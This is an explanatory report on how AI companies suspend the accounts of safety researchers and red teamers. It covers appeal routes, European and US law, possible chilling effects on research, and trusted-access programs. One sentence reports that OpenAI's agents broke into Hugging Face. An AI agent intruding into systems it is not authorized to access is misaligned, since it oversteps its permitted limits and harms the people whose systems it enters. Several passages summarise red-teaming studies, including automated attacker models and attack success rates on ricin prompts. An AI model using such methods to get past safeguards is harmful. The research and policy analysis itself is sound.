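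| OpenAI permanent closure | Link in the closure email | Account closure appeal form |
| OpenAI account inaccessible, no email received | OpenAI Support, through the Help Center | None listed |
| Anthropic warning | Email explaining the situation, with account information | None listed |
| Anthropic ban | Form on claude.ai, after logging in with the banned account | None listed |
| Anthropic hold on an organization | "Request a review" button, after logging in | None listed |

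OpenAI asks anyone contesting a warning or closure for the user ID and organization ID, relevant information about the account's activity, and an explanation of why the decision was a mistake. If someone else may have used the account, OpenAI also asks for the dates and the steps the owner has taken to secure it. A research team should write down both IDs while its account still works, because it may not be able to look them up later.

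Anthropic doesn't list the evidence it wants from banned users, and nobody can open the appeal form without logging in. Anthropic's instructions also don't mention a separate form for API accounts. According to chasepd, the security worker whose ban covered the Claude app and the API, Anthropic introduced an appeal form for security professionals a few weeks after chasepd appealed. Anthropic doesn't mention that form in its general article on appeals.

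Google's procedure is less clear. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, describes clicking "Submit Appeal" and filling in a form. The user expected to regain access within 24 to 72 hours but was still waiting after 90 hours. The procedure may differ for the Gemini app and API.

### What the company reveals and who decides

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, but doesn't promise that it will. Anthropic's consumer terms for Europe let the company suspend users without notice if it believes they have materially broken the terms.

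The notices users describe are often vague. In *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26*, a software developer reports that OpenAI's notice mentioned abuse and a policy violation but no product, period or request. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, the owner of an API organization complains that OpenAI never cited a specific violation.

The developer accepted that OpenAI couldn't reveal its detection rules and asked only for the policy category, the approximate dates and the product. A research team could use a notice such as "suspected hacking, API, October 3 to 5" to work out which experiment to explain, while an attacker would learn little from it about which wording had triggered the classifier.

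OpenAI wrote in its transparency report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals from users with terminated accounts. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can investigate but does not specify whether a person reads every appeal.

Some suspended users doubt that anyone read their appeals. One is tanwe, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs who had used ChatGPT to screen résumés containing terms such as "exploit development" (*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*). OpenAI rejected tanwe's appeal in words that tanwe had seen other users quote, but this is weak evidence because human reviewers also use templates. A developer's case is stronger evidence. OpenAI rejected the developer's appeal almost immediately, despite its detailed explanation and attachments. On June 30, four days after closing the account, OpenAI rejected the appeal again, this time for missing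 a 180-day window for appeals. A careful reader would not have made that mistake, though the ticketing system may have introduced it after someone had reviewed the case.

OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* gives the company's only time target, which aims for reviews of reports, appeals and complaints to finish within 10 business days, or longer for complex reports. It is unclear whether this target applies to users outside the UK. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25, many affected users still waiting*, a support representative told a customer who asked about an appeal that OpenAI could not provide a timeline. Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and more email.

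A researcher should assume that the first appeal may be the only one. OpenAI told tanwe that it would not consider further appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, a representative advised another user to appeal again, but the user replied that the system wouldn't allow it. OpenAI also warns that it may act against users who misuse the complaints process, so sending the same appeal repeatedly could make matters worse.

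### What can a safety researcher argue?

The best argument depends on whether the research broke the rules. A researcher who asked 200 exam questions about viruses can argue that a classifier wrongly flagged a test as weapons work. The question list, the scoring script and the dates of the runs would support this. Someone who ran the toy auction can send the code, which shows that the other bidders were computer programs and that no real person could lose money.

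A red teamer is in a weaker position because the evidence that proves the work was research also proves the violation. A log of 300 jailbreak attempts, each with a score and a note on the method, looks like a careful study, but it also documents what OpenAI calls "unsolicited safety testing" and what Anthropic forbids without prior authorization. The red teamer can't honestly claim that the flag was false, and can only ask the company to make an exception for work that was meant to help.

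Neither company's appeal instructions mention research as a reason to restore an account. A reviewer could still consider it, but the researcher can't know in advance whether an explanation will help or be treated as an admission of wrongdoing. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not know the criteria for appeals or whether companies reinstated people who had done public interest research.

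### Recovering data and money

Anthropic lets users with banned individual accounts log in to export their data or delete the account, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Its European terms also allow it to delete a user's data after ending their access, so a banned researcher should export the data first.

OpenAI's guide to closures doesn't explain how to export data from a closed account. One developer could not log in to use the normal export and tried OpenAI's privacy portal instead. The portal offered no export, only a referral to the Help Center, and support replied with a general article about exporting data. A team that keeps its own copy of every prompt and answer avoids this problem and has evidence for its appeal.

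Companies may treat subscriptions and prepaid API credit differently. Anthropic refunded chasepd's subscription but not the API funds. The European terms would not have required even the subscription refund, because they rule out any refund after a material breach. For the closed API organization, OpenAI passed a refund request to a billing specialist separately from the appeal. The developer asked OpenAI to handle the appeal, the refund and the data request separately, which is sensible because a company might grant one and refuse another.

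### What has changed since 2024?

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement.

An appeals process does not help everyone. Midjourney was one of the three companies that appeared to have one, but the same paper cites its bans of Reid Southen as an example of suspension without an opportunity to appeal.

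The clearest change is at Anthropic, which now has an appeal form and a review button for organizations, and publishes appeal totals every six months. It was already receiving appeals in the second half of 2024, so either the change came soon after the comparison or the group missed an existing process. OpenAI already had a process and now explains which link or form to use for each type of decision.

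Users can find the appeal form more easily than in 2024, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the standard of proof it applies, examples of successful appeals, or a rule for research.

### The doctoral student who stayed locked out

An appeal can succeed without restoring access, as happened to one doctoral student. The only known sources for this case are the student's own post on OpenAI's forum (*Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*) and a short staff reply.

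The student studies the security of large language models, including how to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the post, academic prompts the student ran in an isolated test environment triggered a "cyber abuse" flag. OpenAI deactivated the whole account, and the student lost access to the API, prepaid credit and more than two years of conversations, including research data and private medical matters. Almost immediately, the student received an automated message with a final decision.

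Some hours later, the student reached OpenAI's Trust and Safety team about the warning. The student says a specialist read the research logs, understood the academic context and withdrew the warning. The post quotes OpenAI's email: "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account."

The account remained closed. The student replied to the email to point this out and received no answer. A second appeal, filed days before the post, had also gone unanswered.

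The student blames a fault in which the automated "final decision" overrode the human one and stopped later emails from reaching staff, but this is a guess about systems the student couldn't see. There may be a simpler explanation. OpenAI treats warnings and closures separately, and the email the student quotes withdraws a warning without mentioning the deactivation. The specialist may have reviewed only the warning, leaving in force the closure, which needed its own appeal. That would still be a poor result, because a specialist who has just read the evidence and found no violation is well placed to check whether the account is open.

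A support representative who signed as Smith replied on the forum, promised to look into the account "from the support side", and closed the thread so that the conversation could continue in a support ticket. Smith neither confirmed nor disputed the student's story in the reply, and the thread doesn't show whether OpenAI restored the account.

If the quoted email is genuine, OpenAI made at least one mistake about a researcher whose field is central to AI safety. The post doesn't include the prompts, so outsiders can't judge whether the work broke OpenAI's rules on safety testing in some other way.

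### Does it help to complain in public?

chasepd waited almost two months for Anthropic to decide an appeal and had received only an automated message by the time of the blog post. It referred to violations of the terms of service and announced the subscription refund.

Peter Steinberger works at OpenAI and created OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for AI agents. According to the technology site Clawdbytes, Anthropic suspended Steinberger's account early on a Friday for "suspicious activity". Steinberger posted a screenshot, the post spread widely, and Anthropic reinstated the account within hours. An Anthropic engineer joined the discussion to offer help and said that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

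The suspension came a week after Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw use under normal subscriptions and began charging separately for it. Steinberger had publicly criticized the change, so some readers suspected retaliation. But Steinberger also used Claude to test OpenClaw updates, and unusual automated activity could have triggered a flag without anyone at Anthropic knowing whose account it was. Neither Steinberger nor chasepd was doing AI safety research.

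The contrast between two months and a few hours suggests that publicity helps, perhaps because a widely read post can reach an employee who can look at the account, while a form waits in a queue. But staff may also have found one mistake easier to recognize than the other. Pliny the Liberator's reinstatement also followed a public announcement, whereas log4j waited eleven days despite heavy coverage.

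Posting on OpenAI's forum seems to guarantee less. Smith moved tanwe's case to a support ticket and closed the thread, much as with the doctoral student's case. So forum users can see that OpenAI answered, but they rarely learn what it decided.

People who post complaints are not a fair sample of those who appeal. Suppose a company mistakenly suspends 1,000 people, all of them appeal, and it restores 900 of their accounts within a few days. If half of the remaining 100 complain online, along with 1% of those who got their accounts back, there will be 59 posts. About 85% of them will describe a failed appeal, even though 90% of the appeals worked. Posts by people who did break the rules distort the picture further. News coverage has a different bias, since reporters will usually cover a famous developer's reinstatement but not an unknown student who stays silent.

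In Anthropic's totals for the first half of 2026, about one appeal in ten succeeded, but that rate can't show how well private appeals work for people banned by mistake.

Complaining in public is also riskier for a safety researcher than for a programmer. log4j could describe the work on the television in full. A red teamer whose prompts produced instructions for a poison can't publish the exchange as evidence without spreading the instructions. Even a summary might reveal an unpublished finding or a weakness that the company hasn't fixed.

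### What European law offers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has three rules that could help someone who loses an account:

- **Reasons (Article 17).** A service that stores users' content has to explain why it suspended an account over that content. As Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, point out, the notice must also tell users how they can seek redress.
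- **Complaints (Article 20).** An online platform has to let users complain free of charge, and it may not leave the decision entirely to software.
- **Outside review (Article 21).** A user of an online platform can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

The social network X tells its EU users that they can challenge an account suspension through its own appeals process, an outside body or both. Chatbot users' rights are less clear, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. Social networks do this with posts, but a chatbot doesn't obviously do it with a private conversation. Someone suspended over a custom version of ChatGPT that they published may therefore have a better claim than someone suspended over private test prompts.

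Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but its overview doesn't list them. OpenAI's report for 2025 is broader, covering ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the Sora video generator. OpenAI acknowledges that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. The list doesn't include the API, so a lab that loses its API organization probably can't rely on these rules.

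ChatGPT's new status under the DSA doesn't settle whether a suspended researcher can have a ban reviewed. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, but designated Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The difference matters because Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists OpenAI's new duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers, but none of these is a right to have an individual ban reviewed. Vermeulen and Lemoine also consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself.

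Under the data access rule, researchers whom regulators have vetted will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. They might be able to study suspensions this way if they could show a connection to such a risk, though that wouldn't restore a lost account.

Claude is further from being subject to these duties. Anthropic calculated that its EU audience in the six months to October 31, 2025 was well below 45 million monthly users, the threshold for the strictest rules.

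### How well does outside review work?

Social media users' experience suggests that outside review would be a slow and uncertain remedy even if it covered chatbots. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not ChatGPT or Claude. Users can submit disputes for free, but the centre's decisions are not binding.

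Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions between June 2025 and March 2026. Over 5,000 were within the center's remit, but it received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the company in about 35% of those. In the vast majority of cases, the company didn't supply the content, so the center could only decide for the user by default, without examining what had happened. Its decisions took 65 days on average across all types of dispute.

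A safety researcher could face the same obstacle. The center asks for the last piece of content that led to the suspension, which is enough if a single post broke the rules. But an AI company may suspend an account because it accumulated 150 flags over ten days, and the last prompt would explain very little of that decision. If the company stores no prompts, it may have nothing to hand over.

Winning does not guarantee a result either. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German body, showing that users ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of complaints about TikTok and 53% of those about LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% of those about Meta's platforms. Three of the article's five authors work at Tremau, which sells software and advice to companies that moderate content, and the other two work at User Rights. All five therefore have an interest in the system's growth, although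 the low figure for Meta reflects poorly on the system.

### Automated decisions and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could apply where the DSA does not, because it covers personal data on any type of service, including an API. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract, but it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

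A suspended researcher would have to show that no person played a meaningful part in the decision and that its effect was significant. OpenAI's statement that staff typically reviewed individual violations would count against the first claim, while an instant rejection would support it. On the second, losing a chatbot used for recipes probably isn't significant, but a doctoral student who can't finish a thesis as a result has a better argument.

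The right to obtain a copy of one's personal data may be more useful in practice. Companies normally have one month to respond to a request. A researcher could use one to recover conversations from a closed account and might also learn of flags attached to it, though a company can withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights.

European users can also go to court. Anthropic's European terms let consumers sue in their local courts, but they define a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, so a person who tests Claude for a living may not qualify. The terms generally limit Anthropic's liability to €100 or six months of payments, whichever is greater, although users keep their statutory rights.

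### What US users can rely on

The United States has no general federal law like the DSA that requires an online service to explain a suspension or offer an appeal. US users therefore depend mainly on the contract the company wrote.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to suspend an account if it determines that the user broke its rules or that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. A user who believes the suspension was a mistake can appeal through Support. If the appeal fails, the terms require most disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court.

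The user first has to send OpenAI a notice through the form in OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*. If the two sides can't settle within 60 days, either can begin arbitration, by video if possible. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, so a researcher who wants to keep the option of going to court has to decide long before any suspension. The terms also prohibit class actions, so researchers with the same complaint couldn't sue together.

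OpenAI limits its liability to what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, that is at most $240. The terms also exclude damages for lost data and lost use, which are likely to be a researcher's biggest losses.

Individual claims in small claims court are exempt from arbitration. Such a claim may be the most realistic way to recover a few hundred dollars in fees, but small claims courts mainly award money and are unlikely to order OpenAI to reopen an account.

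These terms cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals. The API has separate business terms, so a lab should check those before it relies on the opt-out or on small claims court. A university that negotiates its own contract could ask for a named contact, advance notice of any suspension and a chance to export data first, but a student who pays by credit card doesn't have that bargaining power.

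## Does fear of a ban change which experiments are run?

A suspension can set research back by weeks and is hard to reverse, so some researchers may avoid experiments that could trigger one. This is called a chilling effect, where people leave legitimate work undone for fear of punishment. Researchers described it in 2024 and it probably still happens, but nobody knows how large it is, because experiments that nobody runs don't appear in any company's count of bans or appeals. Many researchers have since moved to open-weight models, which they can run without an account. Fear of bans may be one reason, but there are other good ones.

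### What researchers described in 2024

The fullest description comes from Longpre and colleagues, who summarized informal discussions among themselves and with others who test AI models.

They wrote that many researchers begin only after watching someone else do similar work, and then keep to what that person did. Experiments that no one has tried therefore tend to stay untried. For example, if no one has published a test of whether a model with access to an email account will help its user blackmail a colleague, each lab can wait for another to try it, and the question stays open even if no company would have objected.

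Some researchers also chose milder attacks. They might test a model's text output but avoid its image generation or tool use, even though testing those could reveal a more serious flaw. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how companies or other researchers would react, so fear of a ban was only part of the reason.

Some people delayed publication or limited what they shared, but Longpre and colleagues thought that the lack of guidance on what companies expect could also lead others to share too much.

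Researchers who chose Llama 2 to avoid suspensions would have preferred to test products with millions of users, where a flaw can do harm immediately. But even in 2024, fear was not the only reason to choose Llama. Researchers also wanted to look inside a model and to keep using the same version, and closed models rarely allowed either.

These discussions were not a survey, and Longpre and colleagues don't report how many people took part, what they were asked or how many had changed an experiment. They acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who decided against safety research, who lacked access to the models or who were deterred by possible legal trouble. A study of deterrence most needs to count these people, so the discussions may understate the effect. They may also overstate it, because the group was arguing for a safe harbor and people who had run into trouble had more to say.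 The discussions are good evidence that some researchers changed their plans, but not of how common this was.

Unclear rules may still make researchers more cautious. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that Gemini API users have to consult the terms for that API, broader terms for Google's APIs and a separate policy on prohibited uses. A researcher who can't tell which document applies may drop an experiment that Google would have allowed.

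Interviews with red teamers could provide better evidence if the interviewers asked about bans directly. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with at least 17 people, including university researchers and a tech company employee. Interviewers asked participants how they tested for harmful content, what challenges they had faced, which automated tools they used and what their ideal working environment would be. Someone could have mentioned a lost account when asked about challenges, but an open question like that can't show how many people changed an experiment for fear of losing one.

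### A team that waited for permission

A lack of permission, rather than fear of a ban, narrowed one recent experiment. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied whether the instructions given to red teamers affect what they find. They had a model write attacks from 45 versions of the instructions and aimed 22,500 attacks at five open-weight models whose licenses allow such testing. They also asked several companies for permission to attack closed models. None replied, so the only closed models they tested came from one family they were already authorized to use.

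The team wrote that it accepted a narrower study "rather than proceed without permission", and it didn't mention suspensions. A promise not to close its accounts might therefore have changed nothing unless it also authorized the attacks. Four of the nine authors work at Google, so working at one company evidently doesn't guarantee an answer from others.

The main patterns held when the team attacked the closed model, but fewer attacks succeeded. This suggests that a study of open-weight models alone would have correctly identified which instructions work better but overestimated how often attacks succeed on the closed model.

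Using milder attacks can also distort a result. On GLM-5.2, the largest model in the study, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the prompts named only physical harm in general, compared with 5.3% when they asked for step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. A researcher who avoided the ricin prompts for fear of a biology classifier would have missed this difference. The researcher also could not correct for it by assuming that more specific prompts succeed less often, because across all five models the most specific prompts about psychological harm succeeded slightly more often than the general ones.

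### The move to open-weight models

Open-weight models have become much more common in research. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, used software to search more than 21 million scientific articles for those that used language models rather than just mentioning them, and found 157,446 published between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. In a smaller sample with better information about the authors, the share rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in the first half of 2026.

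These papers come from all fields, and most of them probably have nothing to do with AI safety. A linguist who uses a model to sort newspaper articles has little reason to fear a ban.

Researchers also don't seem to be avoiding accounts in general. Llama can be used without an account, yet its share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 22.0%. Papers with a Chinese institution, or a first or last author with a Chinese name, made up 39% of the smaller sample but accounted for 60% of the increase. Some of these researchers may work in countries where companies such as Anthropic offer no service, which would keep them from using closed models whatever they study.

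Fear could still have pushed some researchers away from closed models, even if they then chose among open models by quality or price. Dunivin acknowledges that the data can't identify motives or separate the effects of price, performance, language, access and institutional support.

More direct reports come from computer security. In July 2026, TechCrunch interviewed offensive security researchers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Some had moved to Chinese open-weight models. Such interviews can't establish how common switching is.

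Refusals and privacy concerns can lead people to leave closed models even if nobody has threatened to ban them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the guardrails of American models hindered the investigation. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI. According to the consultancy LRQA, the model accepted every prompt, and because it ran locally, no internal data left the company's network. LRQA adds that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting language models.

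Security researchers use the model as a tool, so if Claude won't help analyze a piece of malware and GLM-5.2 will, they can switch and finish the job. AI safety researchers often study the model itself. Someone who wants to know whether Claude deceives its users can't find out by testing GLM-5.2, so switching models changes the research question. The reports from security are more relevant to safety researchers who develop general methods, such as a new way to detect lies, because they can often try the method on any capable model.

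### Other reasons to choose an open-weight model

Much safety research needs access to a model's internals, which ordinary accounts on closed models don't provide. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. They compared networks that saw only the reply with others that also saw word probabilities or the numbers inside the model's hidden layers. Most of the improvement came from access to a single hidden layer, while more data and larger networks helped only modestly. They used four open-weight models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and could not have run the same test on ChatGPT even if OpenAI had promised not to suspend anyone.

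Research that changes a model shows the same divide between open-weight and closed models. *Modelpedia* (2026) cataloged findings from 2024 and 2025 papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Findings that came from intervening on a model were spread across many open-weight models, but almost none involved closed ones.

A high share of open-weight models in safety papers would be expected even if nobody feared a ban, because researchers in the two largest areas of safety research often need to examine or retrain a model. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis of three major machine learning conferences, the largest area is interpretability and the second is alignment training, ahead of work on attacks and red teaming.

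Another reason to use open-weight models is reproducibility. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested five of them in 1.2 million trials to examine when models give in to a user's false medical claims. The study used open-weight models partly because they stay the same throughout an experiment once downloaded, whereas a company may change the model behind its API without notice. Its other stated reasons were that it needed complete records of the models' reasoning, which closed APIs don't provide, and that privacy rules push hospitals toward models they can run themselves. The team may also have worried about bans without saying so, but the stated reasons are enough to explain the choice.

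A closed model can also become unavailable to everyone at once. When US export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, a researcher mid-study would have lost access without breaking any rule.

Cost can favor open-weight or closed models, depending on the size of model needed. Small open-weight models are cheap to run, and Feffer and colleagues chose their attacking model partly because it fitted on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. For frontier-class models, Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* calls running them in-house unrealistic for most security teams because of the hardware, staff and research required. Feffer and colleagues could run GLM-5.2 only in a compressed form, and they warn that compression may have weakened its safeguards. A researcher who avoids a closed model for fear of a ban may therefore end up testing an altered version of an open one.

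Closed models have advantages for experiments that only send prompts. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that the best models tend to be closed and that their APIs spare researchers from running their own hardware. Prompt-only experiments are therefore the best place to look for a chilling effect. If researchers avoid closed models even there, a need for access to model internals can't be the reason.

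### Researchers still publish attacks on closed models

Fear of a ban hasn't stopped researchers from testing closed models, whatever its other effects. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes attacks on agents that work with other companies' online software. It covers eight closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the team reached through the production APIs that customers use. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) appeared in the same month as Fable 5. It used an automated system in which one model attacks another and adapts when the target refuses, the kind of persistence that account monitoring is meant to catch.

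Broad comparisons also include closed models. *aiXamine* (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In Dunivin's count across all fields, 64.6% of the 2026 papers that used several model families included GPT, 32.9% included Gemini and 24.4% included Claude.

Researchers also continue to study dangerous domains. *SciHazard* (2026) tested 31 open and closed models on hazardous scientific requests. The closed models refused 58.2% of requests on average and the open ones 44.0%. When the models did answer, the two groups' answers were about equally harmful. A researcher who tested only open models would have judged the harmfulness of closed models' answers fairly well but underestimated how often closed models refuse.

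These studies are evidence against the claim that bans make outside testing of closed models impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that no team drops a study for fear of a ban. If 100 teams planned such a study and 20 dropped it out of fear, readers would see 80 papers and have no way of knowing about the other 20. Some of the teams that published may also have had permission, as Feffer and colleagues did for one family of models.

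The published studies can't rule out the subtler effects from 2024 either. A researcher who copies an established test or leaves out the most alarming prompts still produces a paper about a closed model. A count of which models researchers test would include that paper but would not show what the researcher changed.

### When is a risky experiment worth running?

A simple calculation shows how even a small risk could change a researcher's choice. Suppose the researcher runs an experiment only if its value is greater than the chance of a ban multiplied by the loss a ban would cause:

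*V* > *p* × *L*

As an illustration, suppose an experiment is worth 10 working days to a researcher and carries a 5% chance of a ban. If the researcher would lose 60 working days to the ban, the expected loss is 0.05 × 60 = 3 days, which is less than the experiment's value, so the experiment is worth running.

Now suppose the researcher shares an organization with seven colleagues, and each of the eight would lose 60 days. The prompts and the 5% chance of a ban are the same, but the total loss is now 480 days and the expected loss is 24, so the lab should not run the experiment. If the company blocked only the tester, as OpenAI can when an organization sends safety identifiers, the total loss would fall back toward 60 days.

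The researcher usually has other options. In the table, a milder attack is less informative but also less likely to trigger a ban, and using an open-weight model puts no account at risk. The last two columns give the value in working days after subtracting the expected loss.

| Experiment | Value | Chance of a ban | Net value if one person loses access | Net value if eight people lose access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
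| Original attack on a closed model | 10 | 5% | 7 | −14 |
| Milder attack on a closed model | 6 | 1% | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Original attack on an open-weight model | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 |

A researcher working alone would choose the original attack, but the lab would choose the open-weight model, even though that result is worth less than half as much. If the lab had to report on a closed model, it would choose the milder attack. Both are among the changes researchers described in 2024, and in this example they result from ordinary caution about colleagues' work.

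Whether an experiment is run also depends on who decides. A student who counts only their own 60 days would run the original attack and expose seven colleagues to a combined loss of 420 days, while a supervisor who counts everyone's time would forbid it. Lab rules may therefore account for some of the chilling effect, and a survey of individual researchers could miss this if they no longer think of the forbidden experiments as options.

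Researchers don't know the real chance of a ban, because companies don't publish their thresholds. In this example, the original attack stops being worthwhile for the lab once that chance exceeds 10 ÷ 480, or about 2.1%. For the researcher alone, the limit is 10 ÷ 60, or about 16.7%. Two labs that guess 1% and 5% would make opposite decisions about the same experiment. A widely reported ban could raise these guesses and stop experiments even if the company's enforcement hadn't changed.

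The calculation also leaves out the value to everyone else. If the original attack revealed a flaw and saved other people 30 working days, its total value would be 40 days, compared with an expected loss of 24. Avoiding the attack would still be in the lab's own interest, but the public would lose a useful result.

### How could the effect be measured?

A simple first step would be to ask people who have already published. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and someone could write to the researchers behind each one. The questions would have to be specific: Which models did you consider and then leave out? Did you drop any prompts? Was the reason cost, refusals, a lack of permission, the need to see the model's internals or the risk to an account? The answers would show how often fear of a ban narrowed a published study, but they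 would miss the studies it prevented altogether.

An experiment could include those. Researchers would recruit 300 labs from across AI research, including labs that had never done any red teaming, and ask each to describe the test of a closed model that it would most like to run if accounts were no concern. With the company's cooperation, they would then divide the labs at random into three groups of 100:

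| Group | Permission for the test | Promise not to suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |

All the labs would get the same free API credit, so cost wouldn't affect the comparison. After six months, the researchers would count how many labs in each group had run the test they described, on the model they named and without making the prompts milder.

The study includes group B because some labs, like the one Feffer and colleagues describe, won't attack a model without permission. Comparing only groups A and C would make these labs' respect for the rules look like fear of a ban. OpenAI's rules for approved security professionals show that permission without protection is also a realistic condition.

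If 40 of 100 labs in group A ran their test, compared with 55 of 100 in group B and 70 of 100 in group C, permission would explain 15 percentage points of the difference and protection from suspension another 15. The 95% margin of error on the effect of protection would be about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from 2 to 28 points. With 400 labs in each group, the margin would fall to about 7 points, but finding 1,200 suitable labs would be difficult.

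A survey could reach more people without a company's help. 1,200 researchers would read a description of the same experiment and say whether they would run it. Half would read that a ban would affect only their own account, and the other half that it would affect eight people. Respondents may give bolder answers than they would if accounts were really at risk.

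## Can researchers get permission in advance?

Companies don't always answer informal requests. Feffer and colleagues asked for permission to attack closed models and got no reply. OpenAI and Anthropic also run formal programs, some of which give vetted users access to less restricted models, while others give researchers free API credit. Neither company promises not to suspend participants, and neither publicly offers a program for misalignment experiments.

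### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak line of security products, has had two tiers since August 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, members of Daybreak Blue get general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while members of Daybreak Red may also do offensive work, using models trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Both tiers cover only systems that the member owns or is authorized to test.

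Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a hardware security key, a small device for logging in. It doesn't offer the program in every region. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a well-known security firm can show more easily than a student.

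The equivalent for Claude is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analyzing malware. They need a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access, which is open only to organizations, adds authorized break-ins and writing exploits. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing reviews. The third tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for it with the US government.

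A university can apply as an organization, but the evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access suits professional security teams. A small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognized certificates. A university lab would probably have to apply as an in-house red team. It would need proof of the university's security program, such as a current certificate, and confirmation that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Red Team Access doesn't by itself authorize attacks on Claude.

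### How narrow an approval can be

OpenAI limits an approval for Blue to a particular person or service, workspace or API project, model and product. Suppose a lab has approval for an API project in which it analyzes malware. The same request can meet different safeguards depending on how the lab sends it:

| How the lab sends the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| To GPT-6 Sol from the approved project, with Daybreak switched on | Fewer refusals |
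| The same, with Daybreak switched off | Ordinary safeguards |
| To GPT-6 Sol from the organization's default project | Ordinary safeguards, since default projects cannot use Daybreak |
| To GPT-6.2 Astra from the approved project | Ordinary safeguards, which only Red can reduce |

Approval can distort a comparison between models. Suppose GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra would each refuse 40 of 100 security questions under ordinary safeguards, and Blue cuts Sol's refusals to 10 but doesn't change Astra's. A researcher who tests both from the approved project will find a 30-percentage-point difference caused entirely by the approval.

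Anthropic's approvals are narrow too. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an approval on the API covers only the workspaces an administrator assigns it to. Red Team Access is also limited to 75 people, including every administrator of the organization. If the organization goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

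### Does approval protect the account?

Approval may make a suspension less likely, because fewer of the user's requests should look forbidden and a reviewer could see that the company has already checked the user. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't say whether their reviewers take approval into account. Approved users must still follow both companies' usage policies. OpenAI can temporarily revoke access over suspicious activity, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

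An approved user can also lose access without breaking any policy. Individual members of Blue may lose approval if they no longer have a qualifying security key registered. After OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed some Blue members, apologized, and told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of readmission. The five security researchers who lost access in August may have been among them.

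Trusted access programs also don't meet the needs of many red teamers, because the company relaxes its safeguards but can still suspend the account. Someone testing whether a rare language gets past the safeguards that ordinary users face needs those safeguards left on and an account that won't be suspended for the test.

### Biologists without an institution

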